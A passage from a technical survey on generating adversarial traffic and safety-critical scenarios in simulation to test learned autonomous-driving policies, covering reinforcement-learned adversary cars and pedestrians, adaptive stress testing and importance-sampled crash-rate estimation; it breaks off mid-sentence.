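# Adversarial traffic and safety-critical scenario generation against learned driving policies

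## Learned driving policies and attacks that act through traffic

Safety-critical scenario generation means constructing traffic situations, usually in simulation, in which an automated vehicle is likely to crash. In its adversarial form, an algorithm chooses how the other road users move. For example, it may make a neighbouring car brake, cut in or drift out of its lane at the worst moment for the vehicle under test. The vehicle under test is called the ego vehicle, and a road user the algorithm controls is called an adversary. A scenario consists of a map, a set of road users and their motion over a few seconds. Developers use the resulting crashes to find weaknesses before a car reaches the road, and for training.

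Ordinary driving supplies too few dangerous situations. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that they are extremely rare in collected data because normal traffic has a very low collision rate. It cites California's 2020 disengagement report, in which the cars of at least five companies had covered more than 10,000 miles without a disengagement (a moment when the automated system stops driving and a human takes over). Such a figure is good evidence of how a car handles normal driving, but very weak evidence of how it would handle a child running into the road after a ball. Generated scenarios fill this gap, but researchers disagree about how realistic and avoidable a crash must be before it counts against the car, and about whether training on such crashes helps in traffic the car has not encountered.

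### What a driving policy does and how it learns

A driving policy is the learned function that turns observations into a planned path or into steering and throttle. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists camera images, lidar (laser range measurements), radar, the vehicle's own speed, detailed maps and route commands among the usual inputs. Most recent systems output a trajectory, a series of positions for the next few seconds that a conventional controller then follows, partly because software can check a trajectory for collisions before the car drives it. Many policies in this literature receive the true positions and speeds of nearby road users from the simulator instead of reading sensors, so the tests cover their decisions but not perception.

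Most policies learn by imitation. Training adjusts the network until its output matches what an expert did in the same situation, and the expert is either a human or, in simulation, often a rule-based driver that reads the simulator's true state. In the plainest version, training looks for network weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \lVert \pi_\theta(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2,$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ is the expert's recorded action and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy.

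The recordings come from competent drivers, who leave gaps and brake early, so they contain hours of uneventful driving, few seconds in which a crash was near, and hardly any examples of how to avoid one. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the structural limits of imitation, along with covariate shift, in which a policy that strays slightly from the expert's path enters situations the expert never encountered, and its errors compound. Two methods partially address these limits. ChauffeurNet, an imitation-learned planner from 2019, was trained on artificially disturbed paths to give it examples of recovery, and DAgger asks the expert for the right action in states the learner itself has reached. Both help a policy recover from its own deviations, but neither makes the other drivers behave more dangerously.

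Reinforcement learning does not require recorded driving. The policy drives in a simulator, earns reward for progress and loses it for collisions, and training shifts it toward actions that brought more reward over the whole drive. It can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone. According to Xu and colleagues, this training often takes millions of interactions, and its reward combines safety, comfort, speed and legality into one number that may represent them all poorly. Developers therefore often start with imitation and refine the policy with reinforcement learning. A policy trained by trial and error has experienced dangerous situations, but only the kinds that the simulator's traffic produced, so if every simulated car kept to its lane, the policy had no practice with one that does not.

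### False sensor data and hostile traffic

The more familiar attacks on neural networks change the input, altering a few pixels, a texture or the shape of an object until the network misinterprets it. Ding and colleagues describe work that optimised the shape of an object on a car's roof until a lidar detector no longer detected the car, and other work that 3D-printed an object which the detector missed on a real road. In both cases the policy acts on incorrect information about the street.

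In an attack through traffic, the camera images are accurate. The car ahead brakes, the frames show it braking, and the policy still responds badly. These attacks therefore need a different remedy from attacks on perception, because a detector that resists odd textures does not stop a planner from pulling out in front of an accelerating van.

The separation is not perfect, because moving a vehicle also changes what it hides. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) recomputes the lidar data after every change to the traffic, since many dangerous scenes involve road users whom the system detects late or forecasts wrongly because something blocks its view. This kind of attack can therefore make perception fail even though the lidar data accurately represent the altered scene.

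Adversarial traffic is a way to test driving policies, and its use does not depend on real drivers conspiring against automated cars. The 2026 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* distinguishes adversarial methods, which search for conditions under which a policy fails, from models of human behaviour, which learn from recordings and should resemble real drivers.

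### The problem in one formula

Nearly all of these methods solve some version of

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \; C\big(\xi(\pi, \tau)\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is the motion of the adversaries, $\pi$ is the driving policy, $\xi(\pi,\tau)$ is what the ego vehicle does in that traffic, and $C$ is a cost that rises as the ego vehicle's behaviour gets more dangerous. The set $\mathcal{T}$ contains the motions the method allows. A variant in Ding and colleagues replaces the single best motion with a probability distribution over scenarios and maximises the average cost of samples from it. This yields a generator instead of one crash, but the generator may produce the same crash repeatedly unless the objective rewards variety.

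If the cost function counts only collisions, the search cannot distinguish a near miss from a safe drive. Graded measures solve this problem. One measure common in the field is time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap closes. For example, a 20-metre gap closing at 10 m/s gives a time to collision of two seconds.

Beyond the cost, a method has to settle what it varies, how it searches and what it forbids.

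Attacks that vary only an adversary's starting position and speed, or a complete path set in advance, have few parameters and need the least computation. An attack can instead give the adversary its own policy, which picks an action at each step in response to the ego vehicle. This is more flexible but considerably harder to optimise.

These methods differ in how they search for adversarial motions. AdvSim treats the driving system as a black box. It proposes a motion, runs the system, reads the score and proposes another. KING computes gradients through simple equations of vehicle motion and uses them to direct each improvement. STRIVE searches within a traffic prior, a model learned from recorded driving that estimates how likely a given motion is. When the adversary is itself a policy, researchers usually train it with reinforcement learning. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) classifies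 the field by search method into optimisation, reinforcement learning and generative models.

How much a generated crash means depends on what the method forbids. Without limits the problem is trivial, since an adversary could appear already in contact with the ego vehicle. AdvSim bounds acceleration and the change of curvature, and excludes paths that hit other road users or cross the human driver's path in the original recording. Every such rule excludes some crashes. The 2026 survey of mixed traffic names the balance between criticality (the scenario exposes a failure) and validity (it could actually happen) as the central challenge of the field, and much of the disagreement over what a generated crash proves is about what belongs in $\mathcal{T}$.

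Ding and colleagues divide scenario generation methods into data-driven, knowledge-based and adversarial families. Data-driven methods replay recorded scenes, perturb them at random, or learn the distribution of traffic and sample from it. They don't use the ego vehicle's behaviour to choose scenes, and dangerous scenes stay as rare in the samples as in the data unless someone intervenes. Knowledge-based methods start from what experts can write down, such as traffic rules, known accident types, or causes like a blocked view. Adversarial methods run the ego vehicle and feed its response back into the generator.

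The families overlap, since STRIVE runs an adversarial search in a model learned from data, but researchers still use the scheme. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adopts it and divides the adversarial family further into methods that train a policy for the surrounding vehicles and methods that directly alter those vehicles' states or predicted paths.

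### The bicycle model

To keep adversaries from sliding sideways or turning on the spot, AdvSim and KING both rely on the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one steerable wheel and the two rear wheels into one fixed wheel. With the position $(x, y)$ taken at the rear axle, as in *BEVGPT* (2023), the equations are

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\phi, \qquad \dot{v} = a,$$

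where $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ the heading, $L$ the wheelbase (the distance between the axles), $\phi$ the angle of the front wheels and $a$ the acceleration. A search algorithm picks $a$ and $\phi$ at each time step, and the equations return a path.

Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) with its front wheels held at 3 degrees. Its heading changes by $(10/2.8)\tan 3° \approx 0.19$ radians per second, and it follows an arc with a radius of about 53 m. After one second it has moved 0.9 m sideways. After two seconds it points about 21 degrees away from the lane and has moved 19.5 m forward and 3.7 m sideways, roughly the width of one lane. Small differences in how long an adversary steers therefore determine whether it just touches the lane marking or blocks the ego vehicle's lane, so a search over a few numbers can turn a harmless recording into a crash.

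The bicycle model omits mass, inertia, pitch, roll and tyre slip. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018) builds on an earlier comparison with a much more detailed vehicle model on curves of constant radius. That comparison found the bicycle model reliable as long as lateral acceleration stays below $0.5\,\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction between tyre and road and $g$ is gravity. On dry asphalt, with $\mu$ near 1, the limit is about 4.9 m/s². The car in the example reaches 1.9 m/s², well below the limit. At 20 m/s, the same 3-degree steering angle would require 7.5 m/s², and the equations would still produce an arc that a real car might not be able to follow.

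They make the maximum steering angle depend on speed, which limits this car to about 2 degrees at 20 m/s. A generator with one fixed steering bound for all speeds lacks this protection. Even a path well within the tyres' limits may be one that no human driver would choose. A traffic prior is meant to account for how people drive, but the bicycle model is not.

### Open loop, closed loop and traffic that reacts

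The term $\xi(\pi,\tau)$ depends on whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the policy produces one fixed plan, and the evaluator scores it, usually by its distance from what the human driver did or by whether it would hit anything. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle carries out the policy's decision, the scene moves on, and the policy decides again from the resulting state. Open-loop tests are fast and easy to repeat, but they put the policy only in situations that the human driver created, so they don't show how it recovers from its own mistakes. They can also give a safe manoeuvre a poor score merely because the human chose another.

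Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank policies quite differently. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paired published results for seven planners to compare open-loop distance error with closed-loop driving score. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for every infraction. The rank correlation between the two was −0.36, whereas a dependable error measure would give a value close to −1. UniAD, a well-known planner, had the lowest error of the seven but the second-worst driving score. Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate link, but they are enough to show that a low open-loop error does not guarantee a good driving score.

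An open-loop score that checks for collisions and progress did much better in the same study, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight planners. The paper also cites an earlier result in which a small network that received only the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration reached state-of-the-art open-loop results on a standard dataset. That network had no input about other road users, so it could not respond to an adversary.

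Attacks work very differently in open-loop and closed-loop tests. An open-loop attack has to spoil only one plan. When the loop is closed, the ego vehicle can still brake once the danger becomes visible, so some open-loop crashes would disappear, but small errors can also build up over several seconds and cause crashes that an open-loop test would miss.

Even in a closed-loop test, other road users may not react to the ego vehicle. Replayed traffic follows its recording whatever the ego vehicle does. *DriveE2E* (2025) combines a closed loop for the ego vehicle with replay for everyone else, and lists real trajectories and exact repetition as advantages and the lack of reaction as a drawback. If the ego vehicle stops earlier than the original driver did, the replayed car behind may hit it through little fault of the policy.

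Reactive traffic avoids this but may behave unnaturally. Many simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead, and how fast that gap is closing. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces it with a model learned from recorded traffic and reports more realistic and varied behaviour.

An adversary's path that forces a collision with the ego vehicle in one run may miss entirely once the policy responds differently. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this closed-loop drift. A closed-loop search has to rerun the policy for each candidate motion, and these reruns take up most of its computing time.

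Four resources recur in the experiments:

- CARLA is an open-source simulator, built on a game engine, that renders camera and lidar data and lets a policy drive whole routes among other vehicles.
- MetaDrive is a lighter open-source simulator that builds roads to a user's design or imports them from recorded datasets.
- nuScenes is a collection of real drives in the United States and Singapore, with camera, lidar and radar data, maps and labelled objects.
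- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains the recorded tracks of road users together with maps, and researchers use it mainly to train and test forecasts of how traffic will move.

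## Adversarial vehicles and pedestrians trained by reinforcement learning

The simplest adversary that reacts to the ego vehicle drives in front of it on a straight highway. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, used a neural network to control the ego vehicle, with the task of keeping a safe distance. They then used reinforcement learning to train the front car to cause a rear-end collision.

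### A lead car that tries to be hit

Every 40 milliseconds the adversary receives four numbers: the follower's speed, the follower's acceleration, the difference in speed between the two cars, and the time headway $t_h$, which is the gap divided by the follower's speed. It outputs its own acceleration for the next step. An episode lasts five minutes or until a crash, so it can contain up to 7,500 such decisions. The reward at each step is

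$$r_t = \min\left(\frac{1}{t_h},\, 100\right).$$

The followers aim for a headway of two seconds, which gives the adversary a reward of 0.5 per step. Training discounts future reward by 1% per step, so a follower that holds this headway indefinitely yields a total of 0.5/0.01 = 50, while a single step close to contact yields up to 100. The adversary therefore gains by getting the follower to come closer, even though the reward formula has no separate term for a crash.

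The training method, advantage actor-critic, uses two networks. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation, and the actor chooses the acceleration. When a choice leads to more reward than the critic estimated, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it.

Kuutti and colleagues restricted the lead car's acceleration to between −6 and +2 m/s² and set a minimum and maximum speed. They also varied the road's friction coefficient from 0.4 to 1.0 and hid it from both cars. The limits are meant to ensure that a crash is the follower's fault, and a short calculation supports this. At a friction coefficient of 0.4, tyres allow a deceleration of about 3.9 m/s². Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 60 m apart, when the lead car brakes at the full 6 m/s² to a minimum speed of 12 m/s. A follower that starts braking one second later still ends up about 28 m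 behind. It would hit the lead car if that car could brake to a standstill at the same rate, so the minimum speed matters as much as the limit on braking.

The experiment used two followers, one trained by imitation learning and the other by reinforcement learning, both in traffic at 17 to 30 m/s. Each figure below is an average over five training runs of 2,500 episodes.

| Lead car's speed range | Collisions, imitation-learned follower | Collisions, reinforcement-learned follower | Episodes to first collision, imitation | Episodes to first collision, reinforcement |
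|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 486.6 | 0.0 | 563.2 | none found |
| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 | 579.2 | 922.3 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 0.0 | 245.3 | none found |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 | 1,030.8 | 2,451.0 |

The adversaries caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation-learned follower and 16 with the other. These counts include early episodes, before an adversary had learned anything, so they measure how easily training finds a weakness. The collision rate against a fully trained adversary would be higher.

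In earlier tests, the imitation-learned follower had looked safer than the reinforcement-learned one. Both had driven for ten simulated hours behind a lead car that performed hand-written manoeuvres, including emergency ones, with similar limits on speed, braking and friction. Neither crashed, but the imitation-learned follower never came closer than 23.8 m to the lead car, while the other came as close as 7.8 m.

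### The manoeuvre, and the limits of one task

Each training run settled on one way of causing crashes, which differed between runs. In one run, the lead car repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the follower approached under hard acceleration, then braked as hard as it could. In another, the lead car slowed until both cars were moving slowly, accelerated back to its maximum speed, waited for the follower to accelerate after it, and braked.

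Both manoeuvres work because the imitation-learned follower accelerates whenever its headway exceeds two seconds, even if the car ahead is braking. For example, a follower travelling at 30 m/s, 75 m behind a car that has slowed to 12 m/s, has a headway of 2.5 seconds. It therefore speeds up, although it would hit the car ahead in about four seconds at the current speeds. The follower probably learned this behaviour because the expert it copied kept close to a two-second headway and was rarely in such a position.

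The experiment shows that a policy can pass a reasonable hand-written test and still have a flaw that an automated search finds within a few hundred episodes. It is much weaker evidence on how imitation compares with reinforcement learning in general, because the follower trained by reinforcement learning also had a memory of earlier steps and an extra input, its own acceleration. Zero collisions do not prove that a follower is safe either. In one speed range the first crash came, on average, after 2,451 of 2,500 episodes, so longer training might well have found more. The task also leaves out steering, cameras and third vehicles. The experiment does not address how often a real driver would behave like this lead car, which adaptive stress testing and dense reinforcement learning take into account.

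### Reacting at every step or following a plan

The lead car times its attack by braking when the follower accelerates, whereas a path fixed in advance might miss a follower that accelerated a second later. One training run therefore yields an attack that adapts to many starting situations. However, a reactive adversary may have abilities no driver has, such as judging the acceleration of the car behind 25 times a second.

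*Learning to Collide* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning to generate an attack that is almost entirely planned in advance. A cyclist waits near an intersection in CARLA, and the generator chooses only four numbers: two coordinates for the starting position, the direction of travel, and a trigger distance. The cyclist starts moving when the ego vehicle comes within the trigger distance, and does not otherwise react to it.

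The generator chooses the numbers in order, so the direction can depend on the position, and the trigger distance on both. It also receives the ego vehicle's route and target speed. For each number it outputs a mean and a spread, draws a value, and runs the scenario. The reward is

$$R = -d + 10\,[\text{collision}] - 20\,[\text{cyclist starts within 3 m of the route}],$$

where $d$ is the distance between car and cyclist, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last term stops the generator from simply placing the cyclist in the car's way. After every 16 scenarios, training shifts the distributions towards the values that earned more, and 100 such updates take only 1,600 simulator runs.

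The generator trained on ten routes with target speeds between 20 and 50 km/h. On four new routes, it placed the cyclist on the side of the intersection toward which the car was turning, where, according to the paper, human drivers tend to overlook people. The cyclist scenarios that human designers wrote for a CARLA competition gave much less consistent results because their parameters suited only certain speeds.

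However, the car in these tests ran no learned policy. A simple controller kept it on a set path, so a crash shows that the generator can place a cyclist where the car will be, not that the car misjudged anything. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *SafeBench*, later adapted the method to eight types of crash that the US road safety agency had identified, and used it against four drivers trained by reinforcement learning. They found a trade-off between the drivers' performance in ordinary traffic and in dangerous scenarios.

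The generator also tends to converge on one solution. Its bell-shaped distributions can cover one side of the road but not both, and separate training runs ended with six different solutions. A follow-up from the same group, *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation* (2020), learns several kinds of risky scenario at once and uses recorded traffic to favour realistic ones.

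### How the reward shapes the attack

An adversary rewarded for any collision will usually learn to ram, because that is the easiest way to get the reward. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) trained an adversarial driver to cause collisions directly or indirectly. Kuutti and colleagues object that in the published examples this driver hit the ego vehicle from behind at high speed. The ego vehicle could hardly avoid such a crash, and in real traffic the adversary would be to blame.

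A pedestrian agent's behaviour depends closely on how its reward is defined. *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling* (Chen, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2023) simulates a car that approaches at 7 m/s and a pedestrian who moves at 2 m/s and can change direction every 0.05 seconds. The car cannot steer, and it brakes only when the pedestrian is in the roadway less than 10 m away.

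One version of the pedestrian earned a fixed 3,000 points for a collision, plus small rewards and penalties for direction. It learned to stay on the pavement until the car was very close. The car needs 9.8 m to stop at the paper's braking rate of 2.5 m/s², so it cannot stop in time when a pedestrian steps out at the last moment.

Another version replaced the fixed reward, which was the same however hard the impact, with one proportional to the change in the pedestrian's momentum. The pedestrian behaved almost identically until the last few steps, when it turned and walked head-on into the car. The average momentum change was 474 kg·m/s, compared with 286 for the fixed reward and 376 for a pedestrian steered by hand-written attraction and repulsion rules.

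People do step out late from the pavement, and a car should be prepared for it. A developer learns very little from a pedestrian who turns to meet the bumper, even though this behavior scores highest on the paper's own measure. The car followed a simple braking rule, so neither result shows anything about a learned driving policy.

Researchers can discourage ramming by restricting how the adversary moves, as Kuutti and colleagues do, or by changing its reward. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) takes the second approach in a simple highway simulator. Its adversary receives 1 if only the ego vehicle crashes, 0.5 if both crash, −1 if only the adversary crashes, and 0 otherwise. This favours luring the ego vehicle into a crash with another vehicle, but it still rewards ramming. An adversary that can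 ram at will receives 0.5 every time, so a subtler attack that scores 0 when it fails must succeed more than half the time to have a higher expected reward. FREA goes further by making the reward depend on whether the ego vehicle can still avoid a crash.

### Unfamiliar behaviour at a T-intersection

An adversary may not need to aim for a collision. In *Adversarial Policies*, the work that gave this kind of attack its name, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained simulated humanoid robots to play two-player games against opponents that had become strong by playing copies of themselves. The adversaries won reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated, and activity inside the opponents' networks differed substantially from activity against a normal player. This suggests that the adversaries won by creating situations that the opponents had not been trained to handle. The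 attack worked better when the opponents received more complex observations, so policies that drive from cameras may be more vulnerable.

*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) applied the idea to camera-based driving in CARLA. Two ego vehicles drive through a T-intersection while an adversary turns left. All three policies receive a small camera image and choose among nine combinations of steering, throttle and brake. The ego vehicles first trained together for 610 episodes without an adversary. Sharif and Marijan then froze the ego policies and trained the adversary against one of them for 101 episodes.

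They compared two rewards for the adversary. In simplified notation, the collision reward is

$$R_{\text{collision}} = \text{progress} + \frac{\text{speed}}{10} + 5\,c + 0.05\,o,$$

where $c$ counts collisions with vehicles or objects at that step and $o$ counts departures from the road or lane. The off-road reward is the same formula without the collision term. The table gives the average share of an episode that each ego vehicle spent in error, over 50 test episodes, with the first ego vehicle's figure before the slash.

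| Error | No adversary | Attack, collision reward | Attack, off-road reward | After retraining, collision reward | After retraining, off-road reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a car | 0 / 0 | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.26 / 0.39 | 0.08 / 0.07 |
| Collision with an object | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0 / 0.15 | 0.65 / 0.28 | 0 / 0.19 | 0 / 0.06 |
| Off the road or lane | 0.09 / 0.28 | 0.16 / 0.38 | 0.91 / 0.97 | 0.04 / 0.21 | 0.04 / 0.17 |

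The adversary that received no reward for collisions caused far more of them than the collision-seeking adversary. It swerved off the road near the intersection, and the ego vehicles left their lanes and hit each other as well as the adversary. This fits the pattern in Gleave and colleagues, but a simpler explanation is that the collision-seeking adversary may have been less well trained, since its reward was still fluctuating when training ended. The ego vehicles were not strong drivers either. Even with no adversary, the second one spent 28% of its time off the road or out of its lane.

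### What retraining against an adversary achieves

Sharif and Marijan then trained the ego vehicles for another 306 episodes with an adversary in the scene. Against the off-road adversary, collisions with cars fell from 0.55 and 0.40 to 0.08 and 0.07. The first crash still came after about 15 seconds, but the ego vehicles now recovered and drove on.

Training against the collision-seeking adversary increased car collisions for both ego vehicles, slightly more than quadrupling them for the second, although the first crash came later. Sharif and Marijan attribute the increase to the ego vehicles being unable to escape deliberate ramming, which left them nothing useful to learn from it. This suggests that the collision-seeking reward leads to less useful training as well as less realistic attacks.

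Even the good result is narrow, because the retrained cars faced the adversary they had just trained with, at the same intersection. Gleave and colleagues had already found that retraining protects a policy against a particular adversary, but that the same attack method can then find a new adversary that beats the retrained policy.

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, tested for this problem. They retrained the imitation-learned highway follower against adversaries, froze it, and then trained five new adversaries against it for 2,500 episodes each. The original follower had 800 collisions per run. The follower retrained against one fixed adversary had 2,490, a crash in almost every episode. This retrained follower also crashed 55 times in ordinary highway driving, where the original had never crashed.

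Letting the adversary keep learning alongside the follower, a form of min-max training, reduced collisions to 1,150, still more than with no retraining. Retraining helped only when several adversaries learned in parallel. There were 456 collisions with five adversaries, 224 with ten, and 78 with 25, about 90% below the original number. With 50, collisions rose to 320, possibly because the total number of training episodes stayed the same and each adversary got too few.

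All these versions were trained with a penalty for departing from the original follower's behaviour. A version trained without the penalty, against a fixed adversary, had no collisions, which would make it the best policy of the set by collision count alone, but it stayed an average of 585 m behind the lead car.

The 78 collisions are good evidence that training against many different adversaries can protect a policy from new ones, at least when the new ones are trained with the same method and can only accelerate and brake. Some later work tests less. Srinivasan and colleagues also retrain their ego vehicle and report that, over 100 runs among adversaries, it earns more reward and survives longer, but they give no collision rates.

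### Pedestrians with more realistic aims

Two studies from 2026 use reinforcement learning to make simulated pedestrians behave more like people, without rewarding them for being hit. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) trains a pedestrian to cross the road with limits on its perception, its movement, and how often it can make decisions. The trained pedestrian reproduces ten documented patterns of human crossing behaviour and has fewer collisions than CARLA's default pedestrian.

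*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty* (Aryan, Raghupathruni et al., 2026) trains a car together with twelve pedestrians. The pedestrians follow computed routes and learn only when to go and when to wait. Each has a hidden trait that sets how likely it is to jaywalk. Although no one sought a collision, jaywalking led to dangerous situations. It made up 13% of crossings but 62% of collisions, so if all the collisions happened at crossings, a jaywalking crossing was about eleven times as likely to end in a crash as any other.

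Training the car and the pedestrians together led to 30% fewer collisions than training the car alone. Aryan and colleagues attribute the improvement to pedestrians who learned to wait when the car approached at speed. The car itself may not have learned to drive better, and checking this would require testing it with pedestrians who had not adapted to it.

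## Adversarial traffic weighted by how often it occurs on real roads

Kuutti and colleagues trained a lead car to provoke rear-end collisions, but its reward did not depend on how often real drivers perform each manoeuvre. Other researchers assign each manoeuvre a probability and track it throughout the search. Adaptive stress testing uses these probabilities to find the most likely crash. A group at the University of Michigan uses them to estimate, from provoked crashes, how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic.

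### The likeliest way to crash

Adaptive stress testing was first used in aviation. Lee and Kochenderfer (2018) used it to find the most probable ways for two aircraft to come dangerously close despite a prototype collision-avoidance system. Their paper, *Adaptive Stress Testing*, also describes a version that looks for cases where one system fails and another does not, which helps a developer check whether an update has introduced new weaknesses.

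Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. At each time step, the search chooses every pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and velocity. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{on a collision} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if time runs out without one} \\ -\log(1 + M) & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

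where $d$ is the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. $M$, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the chosen action lies from the average one, relative to how much actions normally vary. A step in which the pedestrian holds course and the sensors make no error costs nothing. The search therefore gains most by reaching a collision with as little unusual behaviour as possible.

Koren and colleagues tested a car running a modified Intelligent Driver Model, which brakes for the nearest pedestrian in the road and ignores anyone still on the pavement. They tried three starting positions. In one, the pedestrian would be hit just by continuing to walk, and reinforcement learning found this crash with a total penalty of only 1.7. They blame the car, which should have watched the kerb. In the other two, the pedestrian had to turn towards the car to be hit, with penalties of 62 and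 52. They blame the pedestrian for both and conclude that these crashes give a designer no guidance. Even the most likely crash from a given starting position may therefore not be a failure of the policy. They propose restricting the search to collisions that are the car's fault, which would require a formal definition of blame.

The ranking by likelihood is also approximate. Koren and colleagues model pedestrian behaviour as a bell curve with spreads set by hand, and their reward does not follow that curve exactly. One step with $M = 10$ gets a penalty of 2.4, while ten steps with $M = 1$ add up to 6.9. The reward therefore favours a single violent swerve, even though the ten mild deviations are far more probable under the bell curve. This also affects their comparison with an older tree-search method, which found crashes with larger penalties partly because it left small sensor errors at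 every step.

The first reinforcement-learning version of adaptive stress testing needed access to the simulator's internal state and a separate run for each starting position. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes a later version that needs neither.

### Natural traffic with a few altered moments

Estimating a crash rate takes more than a list of likely crashes, so Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) first built a model of natural highway driving in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. They took recordings from two Michigan research programmes and kept only daylight driving on dry highways at 20 to 40 m/s. This left about 186 million data points and 14,000 lane changes.

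In the simulation, each surrounding car chooses once a second among 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and +2 m/s². The probability of each manoeuvre is the share of recorded drivers who chose it in a similar situation. Drawing every car's manoeuvres from these probabilities produces natural traffic, with crashes about as rare as the data imply.

To make crashes more frequent, the method gives each possible manoeuvre $u$ in situation $s$ a criticality,

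$$V(u \mid s) = P(u \mid s) \times P(\text{crash} \mid s, u).$$

A manoeuvre scores high only if real drivers perform it and it would endanger the car under test. Estimating the danger requires predicting how that car will respond. Feng and colleagues treat the car as a black box, so they predict its response with a substitute driver model built from the Intelligent Driver Model and a standard lane-changing model.

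At each step, the car with the largest total criticality becomes the adversary, and if every total is zero, no car does. The adversary draws its manoeuvre from

$$q(u \mid s) = \varepsilon\, P(u \mid s) + (1-\varepsilon)\, \frac{V(u \mid s)}{\sum_{u'} V(u' \mid s)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of natural behaviour that remains, and 0.5 is the recommended value. All other cars drive naturally. The method altered about six manoeuvres per mile, fewer than 2% of those that nearby cars made.

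### Counting a provoked crash at its natural frequency

Traffic altered in this way produces far too many crashes. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, corrects the count by multiplying each crash by the probability of the adversary's manoeuvres in natural traffic and dividing by their probability in the test:

$$\text{crash rate} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{crash in test } i] \prod_{k} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}.$$

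Here $n$ is the number of tests, and the product covers only the moments at which the method had an adversary.

Suppose the adversary cuts in dangerously in one test out of 100, while real drivers would do so in one out of a million. A crash caused by this cut-in then counts as $10^{-6}/10^{-2}$, or one ten-thousandth of a crash. In 10,000 tests, the cut-in happens about 100 times. If the car crashes in half of these cases, the raw rate is 50 crashes in 10,000 tests, but the weighted rate is 50 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one crash in two million tests. Testing in natural traffic would give the same rate, since one test in a million contains the cut-in and half of those end in a crash, but it would take an average of two million tests to produce one crash.

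The estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the rate in simulated natural traffic, as long as the altered traffic can still produce every crash that natural traffic can. The $\varepsilon$ term guarantees this condition and also caps each factor in the product at $1/\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ no single moment can more than double the weight of a crash.

Altering every car at every step would also be unbiased, but it would be useless in practice because each weight would be a product of hundreds of factors, and a few enormous weights could determine the whole estimate. Feng and colleagues avoid this by altering one car at a few moments. They justify the choice with US data from 2018, when about 91.5% of fatal injuries occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles.

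The tests used two simulated cars: AV-I, which followed fixed rules, and AV-II, which ran a policy trained by reinforcement learning. AV-I had an estimated one crash per 513,000 miles and AV-II one per 1.54 million, compared with one per 479,000 miles for human drivers on US highways. The measure of efficiency was the number of tests needed for a 90% confidence interval extending 30% either side of the estimate. In natural traffic, this precision takes about 30 crashes. The altered traffic reached it about 500 times faster for AV-I and 6,000 times faster for AV-II.

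These factors are uncertain. When Feng and colleagues repeated the tests ten times for each of three values of $\varepsilon$, the averages implied a gain of about 240 to 390 times for AV-I and 15,000 to 62,000 times for AV-II.

### Training on critical moments only

The 2021 method uses one fixed formula to set how often the adversary attacks. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead trained a neural network to set the probability of an attack at each moment. The criticality score still determines the adversary and its manoeuvre.

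Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task, since at most moments nothing a nearby car does can affect whether a crash follows. Training adjusts the network by terms of the form

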